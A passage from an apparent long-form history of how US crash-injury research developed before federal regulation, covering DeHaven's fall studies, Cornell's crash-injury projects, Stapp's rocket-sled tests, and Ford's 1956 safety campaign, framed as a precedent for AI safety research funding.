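# How car crash research was neglected until the 1966 safety law, and what that history says about AI safety research

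## What a crash does to the body, and who could have studied it

Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects the people inside it in a crash, as distinct from how well it avoids one. American companies sold cars for half a century before anyone studied the subject much. A few doctors, engineers and air force officers did most of the early work on small budgets. Crashworthiness became a federal responsibility only in 1966, when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set binding safety standards for new cars. People who think the companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do too little safety research sometimes cite this history as a precedent. Whether it is a good one depends partly on what crash researchers were trying to learn and who could pay them.

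About 49,000 people died on American roads in 1965, some 10,000 more than a decade earlier. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900 - 2024* (2026) gives a lower count for 1965, 47,089, or 5.30 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. (In 2024 the figures were 39,254 and 1.19.) Deaths per mile had been falling, with interruptions, since before the First World War, so by that measure driving was getting safer long before the federal government regulated car design. But between 1961 and 1966 the rate rose from 4.92 to 5.50.

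Injuries are harder to count. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, William Haddon used the National Health Survey to put the number at more than four million a year. Haddon was a physician and the first head of the federal highway safety agency that grew out of the 1966 laws, and he wrote the paper in the late 1960s, when he had a program to defend. He also estimated that the interiors of at least one car in five would injure someone in a crash before the car was scrapped. The one-in-five estimate rests on assumptions that he and a colleague, James Goddard, had set out a few years earlier, and he admitted that nobody had precise data.

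### Preventing a crash and surviving one

Haddon divided the problem into three phases. Before the crash, alcohol, blowouts and bad roads make a collision more likely. During the crash, the design of the car affects who gets hurt and how badly. Afterward, the quality of the ambulance service determines whether some of the injured survive. Most people concerned with road safety before the 1960s worked on the first phase, and some of them argued that crashes were too rare to be worth designing for. The historian John Heitmann writes in *Automobile Safety* that industry representatives maintained that drivers, not the design of the car, caused accidents and injuries.

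Haddon answered this with the one-in-five estimate. If it is roughly right, a carmaker can expect a large share of its cars to crash with people in them, whoever is at fault. When a driver causes a collision by drinking, his passenger can still break a jaw on the dashboard.

When a car hits a wall, there are two collisions. In the first, the car hits the wall and its front end crumples as it stops. Unless something ties them to the car, the people inside keep moving at its original speed until they hit the steering wheel, the dashboard, the windshield or the road outside. Researchers call an occupant's impact with the inside of the car the second collision. Elmer Paul, an Indiana State Police sergeant, coined the phrase in the 1950s, but the idea is older. TRL, the British transport research laboratory, credits it to Claire Straith, a plastic surgeon who treated the faces of crash victims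 in the 1930s.

*The Mechanics of Automobile Collisions* (Rosenthal, Bort and colleagues, 1972), a US Naval Research Laboratory report, reproduces a rough breakdown of occupant deaths by cause. The steering wheel accounted for about 20 percent, the instrument panel and the windshield for 8 percent each, and ejection from the car for another 27 percent. The sample was small, and according to the same report, earlier accident studies had paid little attention to proper sampling, so the shares are reliable to little more than an order of magnitude.

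### Stopping distance

How hard a body stops depends on its speed and on the distance over which it loses that speed. Suppose it slows at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* to rest. That takes a time *t* = *v*/*a*. Its average speed on the way down is *v*/2, so it covers a distance *d* = (*v*/2) × *t* = *v*²/2*a*. Rearranged:

*a* = *v*²/2*d*

Rosenthal and colleagues derive the same result from energy. The stopping force must do work over the distance *d* equal to the moving body's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², and the mass cancels.

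A person in a car traveling at 30 miles per hour is moving at 13.4 meters per second. If the deceleration is steady, it equals the square of that speed divided by twice the stopping distance. A person who stops over 0.6 meters decelerates at about 150 meters per second squared, or 15 times the acceleration of gravity (15 g). A person who stops over 5 centimeters, which is all a hard dashboard gives, decelerates at about 183 g. The force on a 4.5-kilogram head is roughly a grown man's weight in the first stop and the weight of a small car in the second. The first stop takes about 90 milliseconds and the second between seven and eight.

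The 0.6 meters is realistic. Rosenthal and colleagues recommended 24 inches of crushable distance for a 30-mph impact, at about 15 g, and thought injury at that level would almost always be preventable if the passenger compartment held its shape and everyone wore a belt. The distance needed grows with the square of the speed, so stopping from 60 mph at the same 15 g would take about 2.4 meters, far more than a car's front end can provide.

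The formula gives an average, which equals the peak only if the stopping force stays constant. Real metal resists unevenly, so the peak is higher. Also, *v* is the speed the car loses in the crash, which may differ from the speedometer reading. If two identical cars collide head-on, both going 30 mph, each stops as if it had hit a wall at 30, but a car that hits an identical parked car at 30 fares about as if it had hit a wall at 15.

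An unbelted passenger in the car that crumples by 0.6 meters keeps moving at 30 mph while the car stops. In those 90 milliseconds, he travels 1.2 meters. If the dashboard was 0.6 meters in front of him, he hits it at full speed just as the car comes to rest. The crumpling has not slowed him at all, and he must stop within the distance that the dashboard gives way.

The main protective devices follow almost directly from this. A belt ties the passenger to the car early, so that he stops over the same 0.6 meters as the car. A lap belt does this only for the hips, and the upper body still swings forward "like an upside down pendulum", as Haddon put it, which is why a shoulder strap is needed too. Padding lengthens the stopping distance where the body hits, so a panel that gives 10 centimeters instead of 5 halves the 183 g. The steering column had been the worst case, a rigid shaft that Haddon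 compared to a spear pointing at the driver's chest. If the column collapses by 15 centimeters under the driver's weight, for example, the average falls to about 61 g. A broad hub also spreads the load.

Federal rules later covered each of these. *Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness*, by Hollowell and Hackney, two officials of the federal safety agency, lists a standard for padded interiors, one for steering systems that yield forward, and several for belts. Another standard limits how far a crash may push the steering column back into the cabin, because backward movement uses up the distance the driver needs.

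### What the body can take

Any engineer could have done these calculations in 1920. But they couldn't work out from the formula how many g a chest or a brain can survive, or for how long. Finding those limits is part of injury biomechanics, the study of how mechanical force damages the body and how much force the body can bear.

In the 1980s, the US National Research Council's Committee on Trauma Research reviewed the field in *Injury Biomechanics Research and the Prevention of Impact Injury*, which distinguished three mechanisms of injury. The simplest is crushing, which squeezes tissue too far for it to spring back. Ribs snap, or the flattened chest stretches the aorta (the main artery from the heart) near its anchor points until the aorta's wall tears.

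Viscous injury depends on how fast the body is compressed as well as how far. Soft tissue resists fast deformation much as a thick liquid does, so it tolerates less compression when the blow is faster. A sharp blow to the breastbone can bruise or rupture the heart at a depth that would be harmless if the chest were compressed slowly.

Inertial injury happens when the skeleton changes speed abruptly and the organs inside lag behind. The brain sits loosely in the skull, so when the skull jerks, the two slide against each other and the tissue between them tears. Some writers call this a third collision, inside the body.

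Human tolerance is the level of force, acceleration or deformation beyond which a given injury becomes likely. There is no single figure, because the threshold varies with the direction and duration of the blow, the area it acts on, the person's posture, and how tightly a belt fits. It also varies with age, sex and body size, and may differ for the same person from one time to the next. The committee therefore thought of tolerance as a spread of values across a population for a given kind of impact, so the 15 g and 183 g above are not in themselves "safe" and "fatal". Engineers eventually reduced the head's tolerance to one number for crash tests, the Head Injury Criterion, and had to argue about what it left out.

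Researchers may not crash living people hard enough to injure them, so they need substitutes. The committee reviewed these, and each supplies part of the answer. Volunteers give exact measurements, but only below the threshold of pain. Cadavers have the right shape and roughly the right strength, but no heartbeat or working nerves. Anesthetized animals have both but are not human. People who survive long falls or real crashes have real injuries, but researchers must estimate the forces afterward. Hugh DeHaven, a First World War pilot who had survived a crash, started by studying falls, while the air force doctor John Paul Stapp mostly used himself as the volunteer. Crash test dummies are only as good as the data used to design them. In the 1980s the committee still called knowledge of human tolerance to impact sparse and the data on women and children highly limited.

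### Who could have paid

Crash injury research needs surgeons, engineers, cadavers, a laboratory and cars to wreck, for years at a time. In 1965 private and government sources together spent $16.5 million on traffic accident prevention research, compared with about $1.85 billion on medical and health research, according to Murray Blumenthal's *Traffic Accident Prevention Research as a System Component* (1966). Research on preventing traffic accidents, which he described as the leading cause of death between the ages of 1 and 37, therefore received less than 1 percent as much. Blumenthal was research director of the National Safety Council and wanted more money for the field. He gave no separate figure for crash injury research, which must have been only part of the total.

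At least five groups could have funded more of this research, but each had some reason to wait for another to pay. A measurement of how much force a rib can bear is useful to every carmaker, insurer and hospital, no matter who paid for it.

Carmakers were the best equipped to study crashes because they had the vehicles, engineers and test tracks. General Motors ran a barrier crash test as early as 1934. Safety might have been a selling point, if buyers wanted it. But a finding that a certain dashboard broke faces also applied to every car already on the road with that dashboard, and changing the design cost money. Heitmann blames buyers' preferences and the government's failure to act, as well as the companies.

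Insurers paid for crash injuries, so they stood to gain from reducing them. But an insurer that funded research alone would also have helped its competitors, and it could usually cover higher claims by raising premiums. States licensed drivers and policed the roads, but they had little control over the design of cars sold nationwide, and much of the benefit from one state's research would have gone to drivers elsewhere.

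The federal government could spread the cost over every taxpayer, and it was already paying for crash research to protect its pilots. But it risked a fight with a very large industry over a problem that few voters were asking it to solve. Blumenthal thought funding could move only so far ahead of public opinion, and asked his readers to imagine the reaction if Congress had approved the 1965 space budget of $5.3 billion ten years before Sputnik.

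Universities had doctors and engineers and no product to defend, but they had little money of their own for crash research. Young researchers also had little reason to enter the field. Blumenthal could name only one journal that specialized in accident-prevention research, and because the subject falls between medicine and engineering, neither kind of department had much reason to hire for it.

Blumenthal describes two competing explanations that people gave at the time for why so little happened. Haddon and two co-authors blamed several things, including the belief that accidents are acts of God, the culture's fondness for cars, and the threat that research posed to particular industries. A critic called Neisser replied that people fund medicine because it has a record of success, and that car accidents have no single cause to attack. When a hazard did have a single cause, as when people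 suffocated in refrigerators, Neisser argued, the public reacted fast. Neisser seems right about crashes, but the argument is much weaker for injuries, because a rigid steering column that pierces chests is about as definite a cause as a refrigerator door that won't open from inside.

Sociologists call research that goes missing in this way "undone science". Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, build on earlier work by co-author David Hess and use the term for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored even though social movements or other civic groups see it as potentially of broad benefit. They argue that because research is expensive and elites set the priorities of both public and private funders, what gets studied tends to suit the interests of people who already have power. They insist that this is only a tendency, since funders differ and some projects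 need little money. Their cases include chlorine chemistry, air pollution and breast cancer, but not cars. They also found that people disagree about what counts as undone science. A minority of campaigners saw research on environmental causes of breast cancer that way, while most thought it not worth pursuing. Calling crash research undone science therefore means claiming that some people wanted it and that those with the money and the laboratories did not do it. Whether they should have done it depends on what the research found once somebody paid for it.

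## Crash-injury research outside the car industry, 1917 to 1955

The first useful findings came from aircraft. After the First World War, military analysts blamed more than 90 percent of fatal crashes on the pilot, according to Lewis (2001), a history of crash protection in aviation by a Royal Air Force doctor. The air services concluded that they needed better pilots, as carmakers would later conclude about drivers, and worked on selection and training. But military doctors also noticed that pilots were dying because their heads hit the cowl, the cover in front of the cockpit. Cutting the cowl back to leave eight inches of clearance nearly eliminated these injuries, although it did not prevent crashes.

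That fixed only one part, and turning the idea into a general study required a man willing to work on it for years without pay.

### Hugh DeHaven and the people who fell

In 1917 Hugh DeHaven was a 22-year-old American cadet in the Canadian Royal Flying Corps. Another trainee flew into his plane, and both aircraft dropped about 500 feet, killing the other man. DeHaven broke both legs and ruptured his liver, pancreas and gallbladder. He later blamed the abdominal injuries partly on the narrow, pointed buckle of his safety belt. He spent the rest of his service as a clerk collecting the bodies of other casualties. In the short biography *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, Ramsey (2015) quotes him as saying that he kept seeing causes of injury that engineers could have removed if they had had enough crash data. When he told people this, they often answered that flying was dangerous and that the best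 way to avoid injury was to stay on the ground.

He gave up on the subject for most of two decades and worked as an inventor, of safety razors among other things. A car accident in 1935 brought him back. Ramsey says he saw a driver suffer severe facial injuries, while Lewis says he was in the accident himself. He then dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, studied the head injuries of fall patients at Bellevue Hospital in New York, and collected newspaper stories about people who had survived falls that should have killed them. He seems to have paid for all this himself.

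DeHaven worked through eight of the falls in a paper on people who had survived drops of 50 to 150 feet, which the journal *War Medicine* published in 1942. A fall is convenient because it is a crash at a known speed. The height gives the speed at landing, and the dent in whatever the person hit gives a rough stopping distance. If air resistance is ignored, a body that falls a height *h* lands with *v*² = 2*gh*. Putting that into *a* = *v*²/2*d* gives

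*a* = *g* × *h*/*d*

so the average deceleration, in g, is the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance.

*Newsweek* summarized the cases in August 1942, and Weird Universe's *Longest fall without a parachute* reprints the summary. A 42-year-old woman jumped from a sixth-floor window, fell 55 feet and landed on her left side and back in packed garden soil. She left a hollow four inches deep, got up and said, "Six stories and not even hurt." Dividing 55 feet by four inches gives an average deceleration of 165 g, but air resistance slowed her to an estimated 37 mph at landing, which lowers the average to about 137 g. A 27-year-old woman went headfirst through a wooden roof, broke three beams and came to rest on the ceiling below with a broken vertebra in her neck. A man fell 146 feet onto the rear deck of a coupe, broke several bones and was back at work within two months.

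The paper is best remembered for DeHaven's conclusion that the body can briefly withstand about 200 g when the force acts across its length, as it does on someone who lands flat on their back. *Newsweek* tied the number to a woman who fell 17 floors onto a metal ventilator box, crushed it by 18 inches, and broke both arms and a leg. If she fell no more than 150 feet, the top of the paper's range, 200 g can't have been her average deceleration, because stopping over 18 inches from that height averages only 100 g. It might have been the peak. The true average would be even lower, because the body itself gives and some of the soil or metal springs back, so a dent understates the stopping distance. The 200 g figure should therefore be read as a rough estimate.

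DeHaven's main inference doesn't depend on the exact number. In each case the blow was spread over a large area of the body, and the person stopped over some distance, even if only a few inches. He liked to compare this with slipping on ice. Ralph Nader, the lawyer who became the car industry's best-known critic, quotes him in an obituary column, *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, as saying that a head moving at 50 mph suffers less force from a surface that bends five or six inches than from hitting the ice. The comparison is correct. The 50-mph impact averages between about 170 and 200 g. A head that hits ice at 15 mph, the speed at which DeHaven thought injury began, exceeds 300 g if it stops in less than about eight millimeters.

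DeHaven chose eight people who had survived falls. Without knowing how many others died in similar falls, his paper can't give a level of force at which injury becomes likely. According to Ramsey, the chief medical examiner of New York held as late as 1941 that no two humans were alike and that nobody could generalize about injuries from one person to another. The engineer Guru Madhavan writes in a book extract on Scroll.in that some people called DeHaven a crackpot. He adds that a purist might object that DeHaven's subjects, some of whom were attempting suicide, did not represent the normal population.

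These are good reasons not to treat 200 g as a safe limit, but DeHaven only needed to show that the body's limits are not narrow. If the body could tolerate pressure only within narrow limits, he wrote, few improvements in design would be worth considering. A woman getting up unhurt after an average deceleration of well over 100 g is strong evidence against narrow limits, even if a frailer person would have died. By comparison, a belted passenger in a 30-mph crash, in a car with enough room to crumple, has to survive about 15 g.

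### The Cornell aircraft study

During the 1930s DeHaven had pressed his ideas on aviation officials at the US Department of Commerce. According to Nader, they recognized his work but did not fund it. The falls study brought him to the attention of John Fulton, who studied acceleration at Yale, and other senior researchers. In March 1942 Cornell University's medical college in New York City opened the Crash Injury Research project, with DeHaven as director and backing from the safety bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board and the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Medicine. Crash-injury research had interested almost nobody in 1917, but money for it was easier to find now that the country was at war and losing pilots.

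DeHaven had investigators report every crash on a standard form so that staff at Cornell could code the answers and compare wrecks. By the end of the war he had analyzed 185 aircraft accidents. He found that when a cabin was distorted but still intact, fittings such as heavy instruments, solid instrument panels, weak seat backs and badly designed control wheels caused most of the serious injuries and deaths. People often survived without serious injury even when the cabin partly collapsed. Serious injuries to the head, chest and limbs were more likely when a safety belt or its anchorage broke. He also concluded that earlier estimates of the forces a body can stand had been much too low, which agreed with the evidence from the falls.

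The sample was small and came from crashes that somebody had thought worth reporting in detail. Still, it was much better evidence than eight newspaper stories, because it connected particular injuries to particular objects in the cockpit. When DeHaven's group presented the results to the aircraft manufacturers, only a few said at first that they intended to improve their cockpits, belts and panels. Even though the aircraft companies had the armed forces as customers, they were slow to act on this kind of finding, as carmakers were.

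DeHaven turned to cars after the war. He compared the problem to commercial packing, where everyone already accepted that a "package should not open up and spill its contents" and that objects inside it should not smash against its walls. A car with weak door latches and a bare steel dashboard met neither requirement. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, a 1970s article on injury control, credits him as the first person to treat injury quantitatively as an exchange of energy.

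### Tracing an injury to a part of the car

Accounts differ on who founded the car project, Automotive Crash Injury Research (ACIR), and when. According to *Safety in accidents* (Gangloff, 2013), a history of DeHaven's work, DeHaven founded it in 1953 as a sister to the aircraft project. According to another account, his colleague John O. Moore founded it in 1952 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo.

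The 1953 version looks better supported. The project's early data begin at the start of that year, and *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities* (1958), by Boris Tourin, then chief of ACIR's technical section, places the project in the medical college's department of public health and preventive medicine in New York City. Cornell's separate laboratory in Buffalo did its own crash tests, which may be how the two became confused. Whichever version is right, Moore was an important early figure. A library catalogue page, The Online Books Page's *More about John O. Moore*, lists him as an author of ACIR's 1955 study comparing injuries in cars built in the 1940s with those in cars built between 1950 and 1954.

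According to Tourin, ACIR recruited state police forces and by 1956 had reports from 14 states and the city of Minneapolis. Officers in preselected districts filled out a special form and took detailed photographs for every crash in which somebody in a car was hurt. The doctors who examined the victims sent in a precise description of each injury. Staff at Cornell coded all of this onto punch cards, which machines could sort by any combination of answers. Tourin's own sample covered 3,261 cars carrying 7,337 people.

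An analyst could often tell which object had caused an injury by comparing the person's seat position, the photographs and the doctor's description. If someone in the right front seat had a broken jaw, for example, the dashboard was the likely cause. ACIR had stricter rules for blaming a door. It counted a person as ejected through a faulty door only if a blow to another part of the car had made the door pop open and the person was outside the car before suffering the main injuries. It excluded doors that another vehicle had hit directly, because the people beside them might well have been badly hurt before they left the car.

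People thrown from cars tend to have been in worse crashes, so the analysts also had to separate the effects of a car's design from those of the crash's severity. ACIR graded each crash on a five-step scale from minor to extreme, based on the forces and the damage to the car. It deliberately left injuries out of the grade, because including them would have made every fatal crash severe by definition. Analysts could then compare people who had sat in the same seat in crashes of the same grade.

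Tourin gives the example of right front passengers in moderately severe crashes. Six of the 578 who stayed in the car died, as did 14 of the 115 who were thrown out. If those 115 had faced the same risk as the passengers who stayed inside, about one would have died (115 × 6/578). Repeating the calculation for every seat and every grade of severity gives an estimate of how many people would have lived if the doors had held, and carmakers would soon have to take that estimate seriously.

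This was a good design for the 1950s, but it had weaknesses. More than 90 percent of the crashes were rural, so the results don't transfer easily to city driving. ACIR also included only crashes in which somebody was injured. If a better dashboard saved everyone in a car from injury, that crash never entered the data, so the sample would tend to understate how much the dashboard helped. The cars carried no instruments, and the severity grade was a judgment based largely on how badly the metal had bent.

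Nader's description of the Cornell work as running on a tiny federal budget is mostly right for the early years. The Army's Surgeon General paid for it under a research contract, through a board that advised the armed forces on epidemics and accidental injury, and the National Institutes of Health also contributed. By the late 1950s, some of the money came from the industry ACIR was studying. Ford and Chrysler gave grants to expand the project, according to the foreword to one of ACIR's own studies, *Preliminary report automobile side window glass*.

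### Skulls, walls and cameras

A police report can show that a head hit a windshield post, but not how hard. Albert King, an engineer who spent his career on this problem at Wayne State University in Detroit, told Hour Detroit's *Body Business* that it is difficult to determine what caused an injury in a real crash because nobody can measure the input to the body.

Elisha Gurdjian, a neurosurgeon at Wayne State, had come to a similar view in the 1930s. He was treating head injuries from car crashes and thought that doctors did not understand the mechanics behind them. In 1939 he began working with Herbert Lissner, an engineering professor. One of their early methods was to drop a steel ball onto a human skull from a twelfth-story window and study the fracture. This solved the problem that King describes, because the energy of the blow is the ball's weight multiplied by the height of the drop,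 so the experimenters knew it in advance. By changing the weight or the height, they could find out how much energy it took to break the bone.

The skulls came from cadavers, and fracture is only one kind of head injury. A person can die of a brain injury without a skull fracture. The Wayne State group later studied brain injury as well, and its results became the basis for the tolerance curve that engineers still debate.

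The work began with few resources. According to King, the researchers borrowed equipment from the Ford Motor Company at night during the war and returned it the next morning. King joined Wayne State University only in 1966, so he must have heard the story from others. Ford and General Motors began funding research there in the 1940s, so carmakers were paying for some injury research more than a decade before Congress took up the subject.

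Insurers as a group had reasons to leave crash research to someone else, but at least one of them paid for another early program. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had started crash tests on airplanes during the war and then moved on to cars. It recorded the impacts with electronic instruments and high-speed movie cameras, so that engineers could watch the crash in slow motion. Its December 1953 report, *Automobile Crash Safety Research*, names the Liberty Mutual Insurance Company as sponsor. The report is in the collection of The Henry Ford, a museum outside Detroit.

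The University of California's Institute of Transportation and Traffic Engineering also ran crash tests on cars, and critics of the industry later cited its results alongside Cornell's. Two private researchers peeled the roof off a new 1952 car using only their hands and heavy gloves.

### John Paul Stapp and the rocket sled

None of these methods could measure what a living person can withstand. The armed forces wanted to know, and they could order and pay for experiments that a university would have struggled to run.

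The US Army had begun crash-injury research in 1936, after two men hit the instrument panel and died of head injuries in an air crash that left their cockpits intact. Lewis describes the tests that followed, in which volunteers went through controlled impacts in two kinds of harness. With only a lap belt, they jackknifed forward and could tolerate up to 8 g. With shoulder straps added, they tolerated 15 g and their upper bodies did not move forward. The army then put an improved shoulder harness into its wartime aircraft. Because 15 g is also about the load in a well-cushioned 30-mph car crash, a federal agency had good evidence before the war that people could survive such a crash in the right straps, decades before most car buyers were offered any.

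John Paul Stapp, an air force doctor with a doctorate in biophysics, took over the question in 1947. The Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio assigned him to a project on deceleration. Its main apparatus was a sled that rockets pushed along a track and brakes stopped suddenly. The first run, in April 1947, carried only ballast, and the sled left the rails. A person rode it that December. The early riders all faced backward, and forward-facing runs began in August 1949. By June 1951 volunteers had made 74 runs, 55 of them facing forward.

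Stapp was one of the most frequent riders. He broke ribs, broke his wrist twice, lost fillings and had retinal bleeding that temporarily cost him some of his sight. On December 10, 1954, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, he took his 29th and last ride. The sled reached 632 mph and stopped in 1.4 seconds, an average deceleration of about 21 g. The peak was 46.2 g, the highest any person is known to have undergone voluntarily. His eyes hurt badly (he compared it to having a molar pulled without anesthetic), but he had no permanent injury.

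The runs led Stapp's group to design a harness with straps over the thighs as well as the shoulders and lap. It held the rider at 45.4 g, while the limit for shoulder and lap straps alone had been 17 g. The air force also responded to the runs by raising the strength it required of fighter seats to 32 g. The runs showed that people tolerate far more deceleration when they face backward, because the whole seat back supports them, and the military put rear-facing seats in many of its transports. Commercial airlines knew of the finding but kept their passengers facing forward.

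Two cautions apply when using the sled results to judge road crashes. The riders were military volunteers, and Lewis points out that most such studies have used young, healthy men under controlled conditions, so they provide little evidence about how a child or a woman of 70 would fare. The riders were also strapped in far more tightly than any motorist. Stapp's 46 g shows what a body can survive when a good harness spreads the load. For someone who hits a steering wheel at full speed, the relevant evidence still came from the steel-ball experiments and the punch-card data.

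The air force had spent years learning how to keep pilots alive at 600 mph. By the usual account, Stapp turned from planes to cars after noticing that it was losing about as many men in car crashes as in plane crashes. In 1955 he held the first of the car crash conferences that now bear his name, where doctors and engineers have compared results on injury and human tolerance ever since.

### What carmakers did before 1955

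Carmakers did more crash research in this period than their critics tended to admit. General Motors ran a barrier test in 1934. Such a test shows how a car's frame and body panels collapse, which matters for protecting people, but engineers also need to know what forces the human body can withstand to tell whether the occupants would have survived.

Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon, had patented crash pads and seat belts and fitted them to his own cars. Chrysler took his advice and recessed the dashboard knobs on its 1937 models, which made them less likely to pierce a face. The 1938 models did not have recessed knobs, according to Hour Detroit, which gives no reason. The recessed knobs were probably not expensive, so perhaps nobody at Chrysler was responsible for keeping a safety feature once the stylists had started on a new dashboard. This is a guess, but it would fit a company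 with no research program behind the change. Seat belts became available as an option around 1950.

The industry's larger contribution was its support for outside research, through Ford's equipment and the money that Ford and General Motors gave Wayne State. By the mid-1950s its engineers were also meeting the outside researchers in person. The first National Safety Forum was held in 1955 in Dearborn, Michigan, Ford's home town, and The Online Books Page lists Ford, Moore of ACIR and Stapp among the proceedings' authors.

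## Why carmakers did little crash research, 1955 to 1964

By the end of 1955, carmakers had access to research on how crashes hurt people. Cornell was collecting reports on thousands of victims, Stapp had shown what a well-strapped body could survive, and engineers at Ford and Chrysler had read the results and believed them. Yet apart from one burst of activity at Ford, the companies did little with this knowledge over the next nine years. Some of the reasons they gave were better than their critics allowed.

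### What Cornell found and who paid for it

ACIR published its first results in December 1954. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a history written for the federal safety agency, the Cornell staff estimated that one crash victim in five was hurt by being thrown from the car. Most people believed that being "thrown clear" usually saved your life, but people who were ejected were more than twice as likely to be significantly injured. Part of that difference must come from the greater violence of crashes that throw people out, but Tourin's later figures, for crashes of similar severity, suggested that ejection itself raised the risk.

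Liberty Mutual had asked Cornell in 1951 to find out how people get hurt in cars, and The Henry Ford's *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car* (2016) lists more of their findings. The head was injured most often, and one victim in ten was facially disfigured. People in the back seat were three times safer than people in the front. Many drivers thought the steering wheel protected them, but crashes often drove it into their chests.

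ACIR's 1955 annual report included an especially awkward finding for the industry, that models from 1950 to 1954 were raising the death rate in crashes that caused injury. Nader quotes it in *The Article That Launched the Consumer-Rights Movement*, as *The Nation* now titles his 1959 piece on car safety. Newer cars were also more powerful, so faster crashes may account for some of the increase.

ACIR recommended stronger door latches and seat belts. The evidence for belts came partly from a study by DeHaven and two colleagues of 1,039 survivors of light-plane crashes. In 1955 Ford compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 without, matched by make, weight, speed and type of crash, and found about 60 percent less injury in the belted group. The sample was small, but the result agreed with the Cornell work.

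Ford was impressed enough to offer ACIR a large grant. John Moore, who had succeeded DeHaven as director, turned it down because money from a single company might make the results look biased. Alex Haynes, Ford's executive safety engineer, then arranged for Moore to ask the other two big carmakers for funding. Chrysler agreed at once to match Ford's offer. GM's engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, said GM had no interest in the project. Moore appealed to Alfred Sloan, GM's honorary chairman, and to its president, Harlow Curtice, but both backed Chayne's decision.

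Ronan reports that Ford and Chrysler contributed $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half of ACIR's budget. Weingroff writes in *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, a Federal Highway Administration history, that Henry Ford II gave $200,000 in September 1955, which covered a third of the program's cost, and that Chrysler and the federal government paid the rest. That implies a total cost of $600,000, so Ronan may have mistaken the whole budget for the companies' share, or Ford may have given more later. On either account, the two companies paid for at least half the program. The Automobile Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, took over their contributions in 1958, and GM then contributed indirectly.

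Nader thought the industry's money had kept some researchers quiet. He wrote that carmakers had begun to finance one research program after its findings became embarrassing, and that most investigators kept their disgust with the industry private because they needed cordial relations with it. Moore's conduct gave some grounds for this suspicion. He had refused Ford's lone gift, but that fall he appeared on a national television special that Ford sponsored and introduced Ford's new models. But Tourin published his study of deaths from ejection in 1958, while the industry was providing funding.

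### The Cornell-Liberty safety car

Liberty Mutual also paid for a demonstration car. Engineers at Cornell's Buffalo laboratory, under the direction of Frank Crandell, rebuilt a 1956 Ford Fairlane with more than 60 protective features. They thought of it as an egg carton. Its accordion-style doors latched in three places to stay shut in a crash, and a bumper ran all the way around the body. The interior had seat belts, head restraints and padded surfaces. The driver sat in the middle and steered with a pair of handles, because the engineers had removed the steering column.

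Nader reported that the car would let its occupants walk away from a head-on collision at 50 mph with minor scratches. This is hard to believe, because a person who stops from 50 mph over 0.6 meters decelerates at about 42 g on average, close to the highest peak that Stapp endured in a much better harness. Lowering the average to 15 g would require a stopping distance of 1.7 meters. Nobody tested this by driving the car into a wall, because it did not run, according to the museum's catalog record, also titled *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car*.

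Cornell and Liberty Mutual built their first safety car to get the attention of the public and the carmakers, not to sell it. Most of its ideas were cheap, like removing ornaments and recessing door handles. AllCarIndex's *1956 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car* describes a second version, built on a 1960 Chevrolet in the early 1960s, with "capsule seats" that wrapped around the body. The first car put the driver in the middle with no steering wheel, which probably made it easier to treat as a curiosity, although the belts, latches and padding didn't depend on either feature.

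### Ford's Lifeguard campaign

Haynes worked in aviation for eight years before joining Ford in 1945. In 1951 he and a colleague, Fletcher Platt, started studying crash injuries, with much the same questions as Cornell's project. Ronan considers this a radical change for a carmaker, because it meant accepting that crashes were bound to happen and that a car's design affected who got hurt. Haynes presented his first results to Ford's product planners in February 1954, and they approved expanding the work. He also won the support of Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division and later became secretary of defense.

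Ford introduced the resulting package, called Lifeguard Design, on its 1956 models in September 1955. Three features were standard: door latches that resisted bursting open, a steering wheel with its hub set six inches below the rim so that the wheel would collapse gradually, and a rearview mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16 extra, and front seat belts cost another $9, according to The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. Ford considered making belts standard. At $5 a belt and five belts a car, this would have cost $37.5 million for 1.5 million cars, and most buyers had never used a seat belt.

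Ford did spend heavily on advertising the package. It raised its annual advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that, about $7.3 million, for safety. Nader estimated that all the outside crash research he knew of had cost less than that, some $6 million in total. Cornell, the University of California and a private group in New Hampshire had done that research.

At its safety forum that September, Ford crashed four new Fairlanes with dummies inside. Benson Ford, Henry's brother, announced that other carmakers could have the specifications for the new features, which the company did not regard as competitive secrets. Chrysler had begun selling seat belts through its dealers in the spring, and GM, which had said it would not offer them, changed its mind by late fall. Meanwhile Chevrolet, GM's largest brand and Ford's main rival, advertised its 1956 car with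 the line "the hot one's even hotter".

GM pulled ahead in sales in late December. In late January Ford's top management told its publicity staff to play down safety, and by March Ford was running new advertisements about styling and performance. Ford kept the safety package on its 1957 cars but added nothing to it.

Nader later gave another reason for the retreat. In his account, a GM executive telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales in December 1955 to object that talk of casualties would put people off driving and hurt every carmaker. Nader said GM also appealed to Ford executives who had once worked for GM, including the chairman, Ernest Breech. Ronan repeats this as the view of several critics and cites no document from either company, so it remains plausible but unproved.

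### Did safety fail to sell?

People in the car business summed up the episode as "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars". Robert Lacey, a historian of Ford whom Weingroff cites, calls the campaign a disaster. He writes that motorists concluded a car with so many safety features must be more likely to crash, and that Chevrolet widened its lead over Ford by nearly 300 percent.

The sales figures make it look much less dramatic. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the industry's fell by 26.6 percent. Ford's share of new-car registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. Lacey's figure could still be right, since a small lead can multiply without many buyers switching brands, and the company totals include Mercury and Lincoln as well as the Ford brand. But *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City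 Garage, finds little evidence that Ford gained or lost ground against Chevrolet in 1956 or afterward.

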